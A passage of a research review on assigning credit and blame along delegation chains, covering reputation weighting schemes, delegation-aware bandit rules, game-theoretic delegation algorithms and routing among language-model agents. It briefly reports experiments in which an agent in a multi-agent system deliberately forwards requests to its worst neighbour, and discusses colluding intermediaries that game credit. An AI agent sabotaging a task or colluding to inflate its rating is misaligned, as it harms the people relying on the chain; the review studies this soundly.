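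For a single handover, they consider several ways to share responsibility. If the delegator takes all the blame for failures, a stranger can accept an obligation and ignore it without penalty. If the two parties split the credit for successes equally, the delegator can build a good rating by getting other people to do her work. They prefer to give the delegatee full credit for a success and split the blame for a failure equally.

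In a longer chain, the executor still gets all the credit for a success. For a failure, the agent in position j of a chain of n agents gets the weight

2j / (n² + n).

Here n includes the first delegator. In a chain of four, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This is a published version of the increasing scheme. Chen and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to penalise the first delegator as much as the last agent, because she may not know that her delegatee will pass the obligation on.

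Adding unnecessary agents to the chain now earns no credit, but it still spreads the blame. Suppose a delegatee in a chain of two expects to miss the deadline. Its weight is 2/3 if it keeps the obligation, but falls to 1/3 if it passes the obligation to a third agent, even if that agent does no better.

The asymmetry also means that an intermediary can have a low rating even when most of its tasks succeed. If an intermediary in the middle of a chain of three passes 100 obligations to an executor that fulfils 90 of them, the intermediary gets no successes and 10 failures with a weight of 1/3 each. Its rating is therefore 1 / (3.33 + 2), or about 0.19. This is reasonable for Chen and colleagues, whose rating is meant to record how diligently people fulfil obligations themselves. But a delegator that used it to predict results would avoid this intermediary, even though 90% of the tasks it passes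 on succeed.

Ratings also determine how much credit agents earn. Each obligation carries a fixed credit, and a delegatee with rating T receives T times the credit its delegator would have earned. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the first delegator has 100 credits to earn and promises 30 to a delegatee rated 0.3. That agent promises 15 to one rated 0.5, which promises 12 to an agent rated 0.8 that does the work. The first delegator keeps 70. Chen and colleagues see the shrinking credit as useful because it pushes agents late in the chain to do the work instead of delegating it again.

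I would expect it to cause trouble too. <br>

The agent rated 0.3 would have paid the executor 24 of its 30 credits and kept 6 if there were no middle agent, but it and an accomplice in the middle together keep 18. The rule also makes reliable delegatees unattractive to a delegator that maximizes only credits. The delegator's expected profit is 100 × T × (1 − T), which is 25 for a delegatee rated 0.5 and 9 for one rated 0.9.

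Chen and colleagues simulated 100 agents and 180,000 obligations. Agents fulfilled about 35 per cent of the obligations without incentives, 68 per cent with incentives and a single handover, and 67 per cent with incentives and cascaded delegation. The improvement is less informative than it looks, because the simulation's design made it close to guaranteed. To represent the incentive, the program raised each agent's chance of doing its own tasks. It did this every 50 time steps, by an amount that depended on how the agent's credits were growing.

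Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between sharing responsibility along the chain and transferring all of it to the last agent. Their own method fulfilled more delegated obligations than a version of ε-greedy that looks ahead along possible routes. This comparison is fairer because both methods had the same built-in incentive, but they limited chains to five agents and tested only one network, a 10 × 10 grid.

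### Authority instead of position

An agent's position in the chain shows little about how much influence it had. Bob might tell Charlie which hotel to book or leave the choice to him, and Charlie would be second in the chain either way. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) bases the weights on how much decision authority each handover transfers. A degree α of 1 means the delegatee acts without review, and 0 means it only makes a recommendation.

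An agent's weight is the authority that reached it, multiplied by the fraction it didn't pass on. Suppose Alice gives Bob a degree of 0.8, Bob gives Charlie 0.5, and Charlie gives Debbie 0.5. Then

- Bob's weight is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4
- Charlie's weight is 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2
- Debbie's weight is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

The weights here add up to 0.8, although Sun states that they always add up to 1. In general they add up to the degree of the first handover. The natural correction is to give the missing 0.2 to Alice, who kept that much of the decision for herself.

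If every agent hands over full authority, the executor gets all the weight. Colluders that only forward a task would then get no credit, but Bob would also escape any penalty for choosing Charlie carelessly. The weights are accurate only if the figures for α are, and an agent that wants credit has a reason to overstate how much of the decision it kept. Sun has published a plan for experiments but no results yet.

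Under De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's RAILS, each handover is a separate signed contract with its own verdict, so no single result has to be divided among the agents. In one of their examples, a logistics agent must book freight below a fee ceiling. It hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier agent, and the carrier agrees to fees above the ceiling. If the broker left the ceiling out of the carrier's contract, the carrier could pass while the broker fails. An agent's record covers its own performance and its delegation choices, including whom it chose and on what terms. This seems fairer than any fixed set of weights, but someone has to write and check a contract for every link.

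### Passing one score down to several services

Burnett and Oren leave divided tasks for future work, but researchers on web services had already faced a similar problem. A *composite service* combines several others. For instance, an online shop might use separate services for payment, shipping and customer feedback. Customers give the shop one score, and the shop's designers want to use it to rate each component service.

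*Reputation Propagation in Composite Services* (Nepal, Malik and Bouguettaya, 2009) proposes a method for sharing credit and blame among the components of a composite service. *Reputation Management for Composite Services in Service-Oriented Systems* (Nepal, Malik and Bouguettaya, 2011) describes the aim as a fair distribution in which no component suffers for its peers' poor performance or benefits from their good performance. The method estimates each component's contribution from its past behaviour, on the assumption that a service with a high reputation contributes a lot.

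Slides from HPI, a German computing institute, give an example in which payment has a rating of 0.85 and shipping and feedback have 0.70 each, for an average of 0.75. The weights are 1.0 for payment, 0.9 for shipping and 0.1 for feedback. After the shop gets a score of 0.7, payment drops to 0.807, shipping to 0.647 and feedback to 0.65.

Each of the three loses about 0.05, the gap between the shop's score and the old average. If the customer was unhappy because the parcel came late, payment loses 0.043 for a mistake it had no part in. Feedback loses slightly more than payment, although its weight is only a tenth of payment's.

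No rule that uses only the shop's score and the components' histories can avoid this. A late parcel and a payment error could both lead to a score of 0.7, and the rule would give the components the same ratings in both cases. Past behaviour can suggest which component was more likely to be at fault, but it will be misleading whenever a usually reliable one fails. Position weights have the same limitation, because Debbie gets the same share of the blame for a bad booking whether she was careless or Charlie gave her the wrong dates.

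*CRP* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2012) uses more information: how important a component is to the structure of the composite service, how easily another service could replace it, and how it performed during the run. In the paper's experiments, this divided scores more fairly than existing methods. Importance and replaceability are the same whichever component fails, so only the evidence from the run can distinguish the late parcel from the payment error. Shapley values, which divide a result according to the difference each participant makes, need similar evidence, and detailed provenance records can supply more of it than an agent's position can.

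## Valuing an agent by the routes open behind it

The schemes in Burnett and Oren's paper differ in how much of a result they credit to an intermediary. In his 2023 paper, Oren tried leaving the intermediary's record out of the calculation. Only executors need success and failure counts, and an intermediary's value depends on the agents it could pass the task to. When Debbie books a bad hotel, the failure counts against Debbie. To decide whether to ask Bob again, Alice considers everyone who might end up with the booking through him, including the five other people he knows who book hotels.

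Oren applied this idea to four rules for the multi-armed bandit. In the standard version of each rule, a delegator compares its direct delegatees by their past results, and each delegatee then does the same with its own delegatees. In the delegation-aware version, the delegator compares the executors it could reach through each delegatee.

### Working back from the executors

Aware ε-greedy still picks a random delegatee with probability ε, but it calculates each delegatee's value as follows:

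1. List the agents it could pass the task to, leaving out any already in the chain.
2. If there are none, the agent has to do the work, so its value is its success rate as an executor.
3. Otherwise, value every agent on the list in the same way, starting again from step 1.
4. Multiply the highest of those values by 1 − ε, multiply their average by ε, and add the two.

Step 4 assumes that the delegatee uses ε-greedy too, so it will usually choose its best successor and occasionally a random one. In the six-agent graph, d succeeds 20 per cent of the time and e 90 per cent. With ε = 0.1, b's value is

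0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.865.

Agent c can use only f, so its value is 0.6. This reverses the choice that a made using naive ratings.

The pseudocode in Oren's paper doesn't quite calculate this. Each pass through the loop overwrites the exploration term instead of adding to it, so only the last neighbour counts, although the text implies a sum over all of them. b's value comes out at 0.855 if e is last and 0.82 if d is last. b beats c either way, but the error can approach ε, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two candidates with close values.

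The 0.865 figure is also based on the assumption that a already knows how good e is. In Oren's original example, d has failed once, f has succeeded once and nobody has tried e. The pseudocode would divide zero by zero for e. If a instead uses beta ratings, which are 1/3 for d, 1/2 for e and 2/3 for f, then b's value is 0.49 and c's is 0.67, so a still prefers c. Agent e gets its first task only when a picks b at random, which takes about 21 tasks on average.

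After that, the aware rule learns much faster than the standard one. If e succeeds, its rating rises to 2/3 and b's value rises to 0.65, slightly above c's, which will be about 0.6 by then. Under the standard rule, b would have one success and one failure, for a rating of 0.5, so a would go back to c.

### Giving untested executors a chance

The other three rules are designed to test agents with short records. Oren multiplies UCB's bonus for little-tried options by a constant, C, which controls how much the rule explores. In the aware version, only executors get a success rate and a bonus. An intermediary's score is the highest total among the agents it could pass the task to.

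Beta-UCB works the same way, but its bonus is the standard deviation of the beta distribution for the agent's success rate. This bonus also shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Thompson sampling draws a random number from each option's beta distribution, without adding a bonus, and picks the option with the highest draw. Draws for an agent with a long record are close to its success rate, while a little-tested agent sometimes gets a very high draw and is picked. The aware version makes one draw per executor and passes the highest draw back along the graph. If two routes lead to the same executor, they share its draw, which saves computing time.

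To compare the rules, suppose d has succeeded in 9 of 45 tasks, e in 3 of 5 and f in 30 of 50, while b's own record is a poor 12 out of 50. Suppose also that e has been unlucky. The table shows how agent a would compare b with c when C = 1.

| Rule | Standard version | Aware version |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy (ε = 0.1) | b 0.24, c 0.60 | b 0.58, c 0.60 |
| UCB | b 0.67, c 1.03 | b 1.96, c 1.03 |
| Beta-UCB | b 0.30, c 0.67 | b 0.77, c 0.67 |
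| Thompson sampling | picks b less than 0.1% of the time | picks b about 46% of the time |

All four standard versions favour c because they count the 36 tasks that d failed against b. The aware versions of UCB and Beta-UCB send the next task to b, and b, using the same rule, sends it to e. Aware ε-greedy still narrowly favours c because it doesn't account for how little a knows about e.

Taking the maximum makes well-connected agents look attractive before anyone has tested their contacts. If an intermediary has nine contacts with no record, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of their nine draws in Thompson sampling will exceed 0.6, so the intermediary will almost always be chosen over an agent whose only contact is known to succeed 60 per cent of the time. That may be sensible with thousands of tasks to come, but a delegator with only ten would waste too many of them on untested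 contacts.

### Mixed results in simulation

Oren first compared the rules' cumulative regret on 100 random graphs of 20 agents, in which any two agents were linked with probability 0.3. He then tried 10 and 50 agents, a link probability of 0.6, and a sparser network.

| Rule | Aware version compared with the standard one |
|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Slightly better |
| UCB | Worse, with C at 3 or at 1 |
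| Beta-UCB | Better with 20 agents after a slow start; still behind after 20,000 tasks with 50 agents |
| Thompson sampling | Better throughout the random graphs |

In the sparser network, agents had so few delegatees to choose from that the two versions performed almost identically.

Aware UCB seems to do badly because it has too much to explore. With 20 agents and a link probability of 0.3, an agent has about six neighbours, so it compares about seven options under the standard rule, including doing the work itself. Under the aware rule, it may have to learn about all 20 executors, or all 50 in a system of 50 agents.

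UCB's bonus also shrinks slowly. If C is 1, an executor needs about 220 tasks of its own by the 20,000th task for its bonus to fall to 0.3, the gap between e and f. If C is 3, it needs about 1,980, but 20,000 tasks spread evenly over 50 executors come to only 400 each. Beta-UCB's bonus is much smaller. Even with C at 3, it is about 0.07 for an executor that has succeeded in 60 per cent of 400 tasks. A smaller bonus isn't always better, though. Reducing C from 3 to 1 lowered the regret of both versions of UCB but made aware Beta-UCB much worse.

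Aware UCB does better in theory than in the simulations. Coquelin and Munos (2014), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, analysed the same rule under the name Flat-UCB, for programs that search a tree of possible moves. They proved that, with high probability, its total regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. But the limit includes a term for every inferior endpoint of the tree, so it grows quickly as the number of routes increases. It also grows when the endpoints are close in quality.

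Coquelin and Munos also studied UCT, which gives each branch a bonus based on its own record, much as standard UCB does for an intermediary. They constructed a tree in which the best endpoint lies behind a series of branches that look poor at first. With 20 levels, even a variant that explores more than UCT would need over 10^156,837 rounds to find it. This result has little bearing on short delegation chains. For ten levels or fewer, the same formula gives a minimum below one round, so it doesn't show that the standard rule would have trouble.

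A compromise from the same paper may suit delegation better. It calculates one upper limit on a branch's value from the endpoints behind it and another from the branch's own record, then uses the lower one. The second limit allows for how much the endpoints might differ. If an intermediary has several similar contacts, this would let the delegator learn from the intermediary's overall record instead of testing each contact separately. It would help less with b, whose two contacts are 70 points apart.

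In dense graphs where nearly every neighbour can reach nearly every executor, the aware versions of UCB and Thompson sampling give most neighbours the same value. They rate a direct handover no higher than a chain of six agents, because Oren's model has no delegation costs and no risk that an intermediary will garble the task. Aware ε-greedy usually gives longer routes a lower value, since each extra handover adds another chance of a bad random choice. *An Adversarial Algorithm for Delegation* reports that a method based on games outperforms recursive bandit rules.

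### If the intermediary keeps using d

The aware rules assume that the delegator knows the whole graph and every executor's counts. They also assume that b will choose the route a would choose. The second assumption held in Oren's simulations, where all the agents used the same rule and the same information.

Suppose instead that b always sends its tasks to d, perhaps because d is cheaper or belongs to the same owner. Agent a values b at 0.865, but b succeeds on only 20 per cent of the tasks that a sends it, while c would have succeeded on 60 per cent.

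More failures won't correct the mistake. They lower d's success rate, but most of b's value comes from e, whose record doesn't change because e never gets a task. If d's rate fell to zero, b's value would still be 0.855. A naive rating of b would fall towards 0.2 after enough failures, so the simpler method is safer in this case.

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi studied a similar problem in medicine in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016). An algorithm recommends a treatment, and the patient may or may not take it. If the algorithm credits each outcome to the treatment it recommended, the usual guarantees for bandit rules hold. If it credits the outcome to the treatment the patient actually took, it can sometimes learn faster but can also repeat the same mistake forever. In their simplest example, the treatment always works and every patient does the opposite of what the algorithm advises. The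 algorithm correctly learns that the treatment works and keeps recommending it, so no patient ever takes it.

The solution is to run both methods, along with a third that counts only cases where the patient followed the advice. A higher-level bandit then learns which method gives the best recommendations. In simulations based on data from a large stroke trial, this produced 9.2 more survivors than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best method that ignored what patients actually took.

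A delegator could do something similar by keeping a naive rating of b alongside its route-based value and learning which one leads to better choices. This would protect it from an intermediary that keeps using d, but it wouldn't lead the delegator to e, because the guarantee covers only the best option given how b and c behave. Della Penna and colleagues also assume that the pattern of compliance stays fixed, but b may still be learning.

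Another fix is to estimate how often b will choose each successor. Agent a might start by assuming that b will send 95 per cent of its tasks to e, and give that assumption the weight of ten observed tasks. If b then sends seven tasks in a row to d, the estimated share for e falls to 9.5/17, or 56 per cent. That puts b's value at about 0.59, just below c's. Oren's rules already assume that a has the information this needs, because a must know who did each task to keep the executors' counts.

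### Contractors that learn at the same time

*Adaptive Budgeted Bandit Algorithms for Trust Development in a Supply-Chain* (Sen, Ridgway and Ripley, 2015) studies a chain in which the first delegator has much less information. A manufacturer chooses among ten contractors, each of which chooses among ten subcontractors of its own. Every agent sees only how long its own delegatees take to deliver. An intermediary's delivery time is its subcontractor's time plus a random amount that the intermediary adds.

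Trying a contractor costs money, and the manufacturer's budget covered between 50 and 500 trials in the main experiments. That is far fewer than Oren's 20,000 tasks and probably closer to what most real buyers can afford. Contractors can't explore unless someone hires them, so each job came with enough money for a contractor to hire its own subcontractors ten times.

Sen and colleagues tested several ways to divide a budget between exploration and exploitation. One method of their own, l-split, tries every contractor once, keeps the best fraction, tries those again and repeats. If it keeps half each time, it narrows ten contractors to five, then three, two and one, settling on the last after 20 trials. Another, SOAAv, keeps only the contractors that did better than average for their cost in the previous round.

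With small budgets, the methods that explored least did best. One of these tried each contractor once and then kept using whichever had the best results so far. With larger budgets, l-split and SOAAv did best in nearly every case. The main exception was a group with one excellent contractor, four good ones and five poor ones, where methods that explored for longer did better because they could tell the excellent contractor from the good ones. Longer exploration helped less generally than Sen and colleagues had expected. It gives contractors time to learn about their subcontractors, but with a limited budget that advantage was too small.

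These results are useful for deciding how long to explore, but they don't show whether the manufacturer can find the contractor with the best network, because Sen and colleagues gave all the first-level contractors identical sets of subcontractors. The contractors differed only in how much time they added themselves, so no agent in this supply chain was in b's position, with a much better executor available than its record suggested.

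Longer chains make separate learning harder, at least in theory. *Regret Analysis for Hierarchical Experts Bandit Problem* (2022) notes that a straightforward analysis adds up the regret from each layer of decisions, so the upper bound on total regret grows in proportion to the number of layers. It also describes a case in which the actual regret grows at that rate.

### Routing among AI agents

The same choice about what to credit arises in recent systems built on large language models. *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) credits the link between two agents.

 

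Each link has a weight. After every task, the system replaces the weight with an average of the old weight and the latest result, and it removes links whose weight falls too low. In the six-agent graph, the weight of the link from a to b would rise when e succeeded and fall when d failed, so the weight would behave much like a naive rating that favours recent results.

*DEALS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a beta rating for each type of task and updates it only when the agent does some of the work, not when it merely forwards the task. The system chooses where to send a task by weighing each neighbour's rating against its backlog. With three agents built on different language models, using the ratings raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 44 to 74 per cent, mostly because nearly all the problems went to the strongest model.

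This resembles Oren's method of counting executors' results, but omits the calculation that works back from executors to intermediaries. In the six-agent graph, b and c never do any work, so both would stay at 0.5 however many tasks passed through them. The problem doesn't arise in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, because every agent could reach every other agent directly.

*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that can contact only their neighbours. Each task requires one or more software tools, and each tool belongs to a single agent, which may be several handovers away. An agent that receives a request can use its own tools, refuse, or forward it. Agents that learned numerical scores for their neighbours from past outcomes completed only 5.0 per cent of tasks, no better than agents that kept no scores.

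The researchers' own system, GraphHarness, completed 53.7 per cent. Before the test, neighbours exchange short summaries of what they can reach, and over several rounds the information spreads through the network. During the test, a language model combines those summaries with the agent's experience to choose a neighbour. The summaries alone gave a success rate of 33.8 per cent, and learning from experience alone gave 20.6 per cent. Knowing what a neighbour can reach therefore seems to help a lot, and an agent can learn some of this without seeing the whole graph.

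Cheng and colleagues also tried telling the first agent exactly who owned each tool and the shortest route to it. The agents along the way didn't get this information, and the success rate was only 33.6 per cent. Some of those failures may have had other causes, but the result is a reason for caution about the 0.865 in the six-agent graph, because a delegator can know the best route to a tool and still fail to get its task there.

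*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting one coordinator control the whole chain. The coordinator learns to decide whether an expensive model should answer a school mathematics question or pass it to a cheaper model, which can pass it to an even cheaper one. It got 98.2 per cent of questions right at about half the cost of always using the expensive model, which got 97.1 per cent. When a coordinator could start with any combination of models and let them pass questions in any direction, accuracy fell to 96.1 per cent and costs rose. As in Oren's denser graphs, having more routes didn't make it easier to find a good one.

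When each agent makes its own choices, it may be unwise to leave exploration to the language model. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had models choose 50 times between two peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The models often settled on one peer within the first few rounds, even when it was the worse one. The bandit algorithm UCB kept testing both and usually came to favour the better peer. The newest model in this test was GPT-5, from 2025, so later models may do better. In a broader set of experiments, telling models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing peers at random, while a bandit rule written in ordinary code improved results.

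Training can also make intermediaries better at delegating. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that hands parts of a task to copies of itself. Each copy earns a reward for its own task and can earn a bonus based on the share of its subtasks that succeed, so it can't increase the bonus just by creating more subtasks. Because all the agents are copies of one model, they learn when and how to delegate, but not which of several different agents to trust.

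In these systems, the designers decide how every agent picks its successor, but an agent that belongs to someone else may pick badly on purpose. When Cheng and colleagues made one agent forward requests to its least promising neighbour, GraphHarness's success rate fell from 53.7 to 22.5 per cent. With three such agents, it fell to 3.2 per cent.

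## Treating each handover as a strategic choice

Oren's route-based rules value b at 0.865 because they assume that b will usually choose e. If b prefers d, that value is badly wrong. A game seems a more natural model here, because each player pursues its own payoff and the others have to anticipate its choice. Afanador and colleagues proposed such a model in 2018, five years before Oren's paper on bandits. They started from a different problem, that everyone in the chain is learning at once.

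### Success rates that move while everyone learns

UCB1's guarantee depends on success rates staying fixed. The bonus UCB1 adds to each option's average comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent results is to be far from the true rate. After n tasks in total, the chance that an option's true rate exceeds its average plus the bonus is at most 1/n⁴, which is less than one in 25 billion at 400 tasks.

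Suppose b has done 200 of those 400 tasks, split evenly between d and e, and has just learned to send everything to e. Its average is 0.55 and its bonus is about 0.24, so its upper limit is about 0.79. But b's true rate is now 0.9. The guarantee fails because the 200 old results come from b's earlier routing.

Afanador and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen at every level of the chain, and that the set of possible delegatees may also change.

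UCB1 can still perform well when its guarantee no longer holds. It returns to neglected options from time to time, so it may detect that b has improved, but the theory no longer limits how much success the delegator loses in the meantime.

### Quitting games

In a quitting game, every player decides at each stage whether to continue or quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets a fixed payoff, usually zero.

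Suppose Bob and Charlie each hope that the other will book a hotel. If only one of them books, he gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both book at once, they get 1 each, and if neither ever does, they get nothing. One stable outcome is that Bob books immediately and Charlie always waits. It is stable because Charlie already gets the highest payoff available, and Bob would get nothing if he waited too.

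This outcome is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only his own strategy. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (Solan and Solan, 2017) reports that every three-player quitting game has an ε-equilibrium for any ε above zero, but that the question was still open for four players. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) proves the three-player result for a wider class of games, in which payoffs can change over time. It leaves open whether the result extends to more players without further conditions.

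*An Adversarial Algorithm for Delegation* therefore states that an ε-equilibrium is not guaranteed in most delegation problems, which involve more than three agents. This matters less than it might seem because, as Simon and colleagues explain, the difficulty comes from games that can go on forever. If a game has a last possible stage, players can find an equilibrium by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back. This also works for a chain that never visits the same agent twice, since such a chain has to end.

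### The delegation game

In a *delegation game*, each agent chooses either to delegate a task or to execute it. A delegator and a potential delegatee play the first round. If both choose to delegate, the delegatee becomes the delegator in a new round with one of its own neighbours. The game ends when an agent executes the task or time runs out. An agent with nobody to delegate to can still refuse the task, which returns it to the delegator to execute.

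Backward induction could help predict who delegates to whom in the six-agent graph. Suppose a pays b $10 per task whatever the result, d charges b $2 and e charges $8. Agent b keeps $8 if it uses d and $2 if it uses e, so it uses d. Agent a can work this out in advance and go to c instead. Now suppose b also loses $10 whenever a task fails, which happens 80% of the time with d and 10% with e. It then earns an average of $8 − 0.8 × $10 = $0 with d and $2 − 0.1 × $10 = $1 with e. Agent b switches to e, and a should go back to b.

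A success rate alone can't capture this difference, because the executors are equally good in both cases and only b's incentives differ. So a also needs to know what b pays and what b could lose.

### How the DIG algorithm works

Afanador and colleagues call their algorithm DIG. It doesn't solve the game by backward induction. Each agent considers only its immediate neighbours, as follows:

1. Agent i calculates a probability of delegating to each neighbour j:

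   xᵢⱼ = (rᵢ,₁ − rᵢ,₀) / (rᵢ,ⱼ − rⱼ).

Agent i's reward for executing a task is rᵢ,₁ or rᵢ,₀, depending on whether the delegatee is willing to delegate further. Its reward for delegating to neighbour j is rᵢ,ⱼ, and j's own reward is rⱼ. Agent i picks the neighbour with the highest rᵢ,ⱼ and delegates to it with probability xᵢⱼ. Otherwise, i does the task itself. If i delegates, the chosen neighbour j compares its own two rewards for executing the task. If rⱼ,₁ is at least as high as rⱼ,₀, j does the task and i updates its figures for j. Otherwise, j becomes the delegator and the process starts again.

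The six-agent graph can serve as the tree, with made-up rewards. Suppose agent a's two rewards for executing the task are 0.5 and 0.2. Agent a would get 0.9 by delegating to b, and b's own reward is 0.5, so the probability for b is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Agent a would get only 0.6 by delegating to c, so it picks b. It then draws a random number, gets 0.4 and hands over the task.

b's two rewards for executing are 0.3 and 0.5, so it looks for a delegatee. It expects 0.4 from e and 0.1 from d, and picks e. If e's own reward is 0.65, the probability is (0.3 − 0.5) / (0.4 − 0.65) = 0.8. Suppose b's random draw is low enough for it to delegate. If e then prefers to execute, it does the task, and b updates its figures for e.

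The example shows two problems with the published pseudocode. First, b becomes a delegator only if its rᵢ,₁ is lower than its rᵢ,₀, which makes the numerator negative. The formula then gives a positive probability only if e's own reward is higher than b's reward for delegating to e. Afanador and colleagues say they normalise the values to avoid negative numbers and division by zero, but they don't explain how.

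The pseudocode also updates only the last link in the chain. Agent b learns about e, but a's figures for b don't change, although the accompanying definition has every player update its strategy after an execution. Without that wider update, a couldn't learn from experience that b had found a better executor, which was the problem DIG was supposed to address.

Afanador and colleagues also derive how many samples DIG needs to come close to the best possible reward. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality again and assumes that the agents are already in an ε-equilibrium, so it doesn't cover the period when all the agents are learning. With 156 agents, ε = 0.1 and an error parameter of 0.05, their formula requires about 1,750 samples, while their experiment lasted 1,000 tasks.

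### DID, the comparison based on the Gittins index

Dynamically Indexed Delegation (DID) was meant to be the strongest comparison method. It uses the Gittins index, which scores each option by its expected future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal if each option changes only when the delegator uses it and the delegator knows how it changes. In a delegation chain, b may improve while working for someone else, so this guarantee doesn't carry over.

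The exact index is expensive to calculate, so DID uses an approximation by Brezzi and Lai. For an agent with success rate μ over m tasks, the index is

μ + √(μ(1 − μ) / (m + 1)) × ψ,

where ψ shrinks as m grows. Each agent calculates an index for each neighbour and for itself. It delegates to the neighbour with the highest index, or does the work if its own is highest.

The paper's formula for ψ seems to contain a misprint. Afanador and colleagues describe ψ as never negative, but their formula makes it negative over a wide range. The intended version probably has some constants outside the square root. If a reward one task later is worth 90 per cent as much, an agent with three successes in five tasks has an index of 0.68 under the corrected formula and 0.41 under the printed one. An agent with 30 successes in 50 tasks scores 0.62 under both, so the corrected rule would choose the newer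 agent over this one and the printed rule would not. If the experiments used the printed formula, DID was a much weaker comparison than it should have been.

### Results on five kinds of network

In the 2019 experiment, Afanador and colleagues compared DIG and DID with UCB1, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. They ran 1,000 trials from each of 100 starting states, in systems of 156 agents. The networks were

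- directed trees, in which each agent above the bottom level had five delegatees
- regular lattices, in which agents were linked to their neighbours on a grid
- periodic lattices, whose opposite edges were joined
- random networks, in which agents found delegatees as they went along
- scale-free networks, in which a few agents had far more links than the rest.

The table shows the reported probability of a successful delegation.

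| Network | DIG | DID | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed tree | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Regular lattice | 0.969 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.886 | 0.866 |
| Periodic lattice | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.811 | 0.863 |
| Random | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| Scale-free | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.818 |

In the paper's table, DIG was superior on only four of the five networks, although it was consistently superior according to the abstract. On scale-free networks, DIG only tied with DID on success. UCB1 succeeded more often there and had a mean regret of 0.228, against 0.340 for DIG, even though the theory behind UCB1 no longer held.

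DIG's biggest lead over UCB1 came on random networks. The comparison was least controlled there because each algorithm's probability of delegating also determined which links formed, so the algorithms weren't choosing among the same delegatees. Without the random networks, DIG's average lead over UCB1 falls from 3.9 percentage points to 1.7. The paper's statistical test compares the spread of the results, not their averages, so it doesn't show whether a lead of that size is reliable.

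The results from the random networks may also be weak evidence about long chains. *An Adversarial Algorithm for Delegation* reports the same success rates for trees and random networks, but also reports that DIG settled on chains of two agents in the random networks. DIG's high success rate there seems to have come from finding one good delegatee, which is much easier than learning how a long chain behaves. The paper also gives the random networks 100 agents instead of 156, so it isn't clear which system produced the figures.

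DIG may also have started with an advantage, because its initial probabilities come from the same random variables that describe the agents' abilities. DID uses the agents' success probabilities only to decide whether a task succeeds, and builds up its counts from zero. An earlier comparison, in Afanador and colleagues' 2018 paper, favoured DIG more clearly because the other methods ran on networks modelled on the stable state that DIG had reached. DIG succeeded 93.1 per cent of the time, DID 91.0, ε-greedy 89.8 and UCB1 89.6.

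It is also unclear what the success figures measure. Afanador and colleagues calculate regret from the "likelihood of successful execution provided by the root's strategies", where the root is the first delegator. If this likelihood is the root's own estimate, an overconfident algorithm would score well. The regret figures are also hard to interpret because they define regret as a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but report averages as high as 1.24.

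### No direct test against the delegation-aware rules

The tests compared DIG with standard bandit rules, which don't work back from the executors as Oren's later versions do. No published experiment seems to have compared those later versions with DIG or DID.

Combining the two sets of results wouldn't settle the matter, because Oren's systems were smaller and his scale-free network was sparse, whereas Afanador and colleagues describe theirs as well connected.

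DIG might do better than the aware rules if b's interests differed from a's, but only if its rewards reflected those interests. The 2019 experiment derived the rewards from the agents' abilities instead.

### Adding a budget and shared rewards

Afanador Leon and Oren (2019) addressed some of these omissions in *A Coalitional Algorithm for Recursive Delegation*. They added a limited resource that delegation uses up, such as battery power in a sensor network, and a rule for sharing rewards along the chain.

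Under that rule, the first agent's share is twice the second's and three times the third's. In the paper's example, agent a passes a task through c to f, whose work is worth 66.63. Agent a gets 36.34, c gets 18.17 and f gets 12.11. The rule is meant to encourage execution early in the chain. If c did the task itself, it would get a third of the value of its own work instead of three elevenths of the value of f's, so it gains by delegating only if f's work is worth at least 22 per cent more than its own.

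The paper gives conflicting figures for what agent a gains by working alone, and whether a should delegate depends on which is right. In the worked example, a's own work is worth 57.89, so a would do better to keep the task and the whole reward. In a diagram of the same game, a's reward for working alone is at most 6.67, which makes delegating far more attractive.

To choose a delegatee, the algorithm treats possible chains of up to three agents as coalitions and estimates each agent's contribution. It uses either the Shapley value, which averages the difference an agent makes across possible groups, or the Myerson value, which counts only groups that the network connects. Suppose a can reach e only through b, and the three together produce 0.9. If the calculation ignores the network and assumes a and e can produce 0.9 without b, b's Shapley value is zero. The Myerson value gives all three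 agents 0.3 each, because the task can't reach e without b.

Afanador Leon and Oren define a coalition's value as the sum of its members' expected outcomes, which weakens this otherwise appealing way to value an intermediary that does no work. If that definition applied to every group, each agent's Shapley and Myerson values would equal its own expected outcome, and b would get nothing for its connection to e. The agents' positions matter only because the algorithm gives invalid chains a value of zero and learns from rewards that depend on position.

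The algorithm didn't beat DIG in the experiments, which again used systems of 156 agents.

| Method | Success on trees | Reward on trees | Success on random networks | Reward on random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIG | 0.920 | 435 | 0.966 | 387 |
| DID | 0.827 | 377 | 0.794 | 219 |
| Shapley | 0.889 | 355 | 0.890 | 330 |
| Myerson | 0.858 | 358 | 0.889 | 329 |

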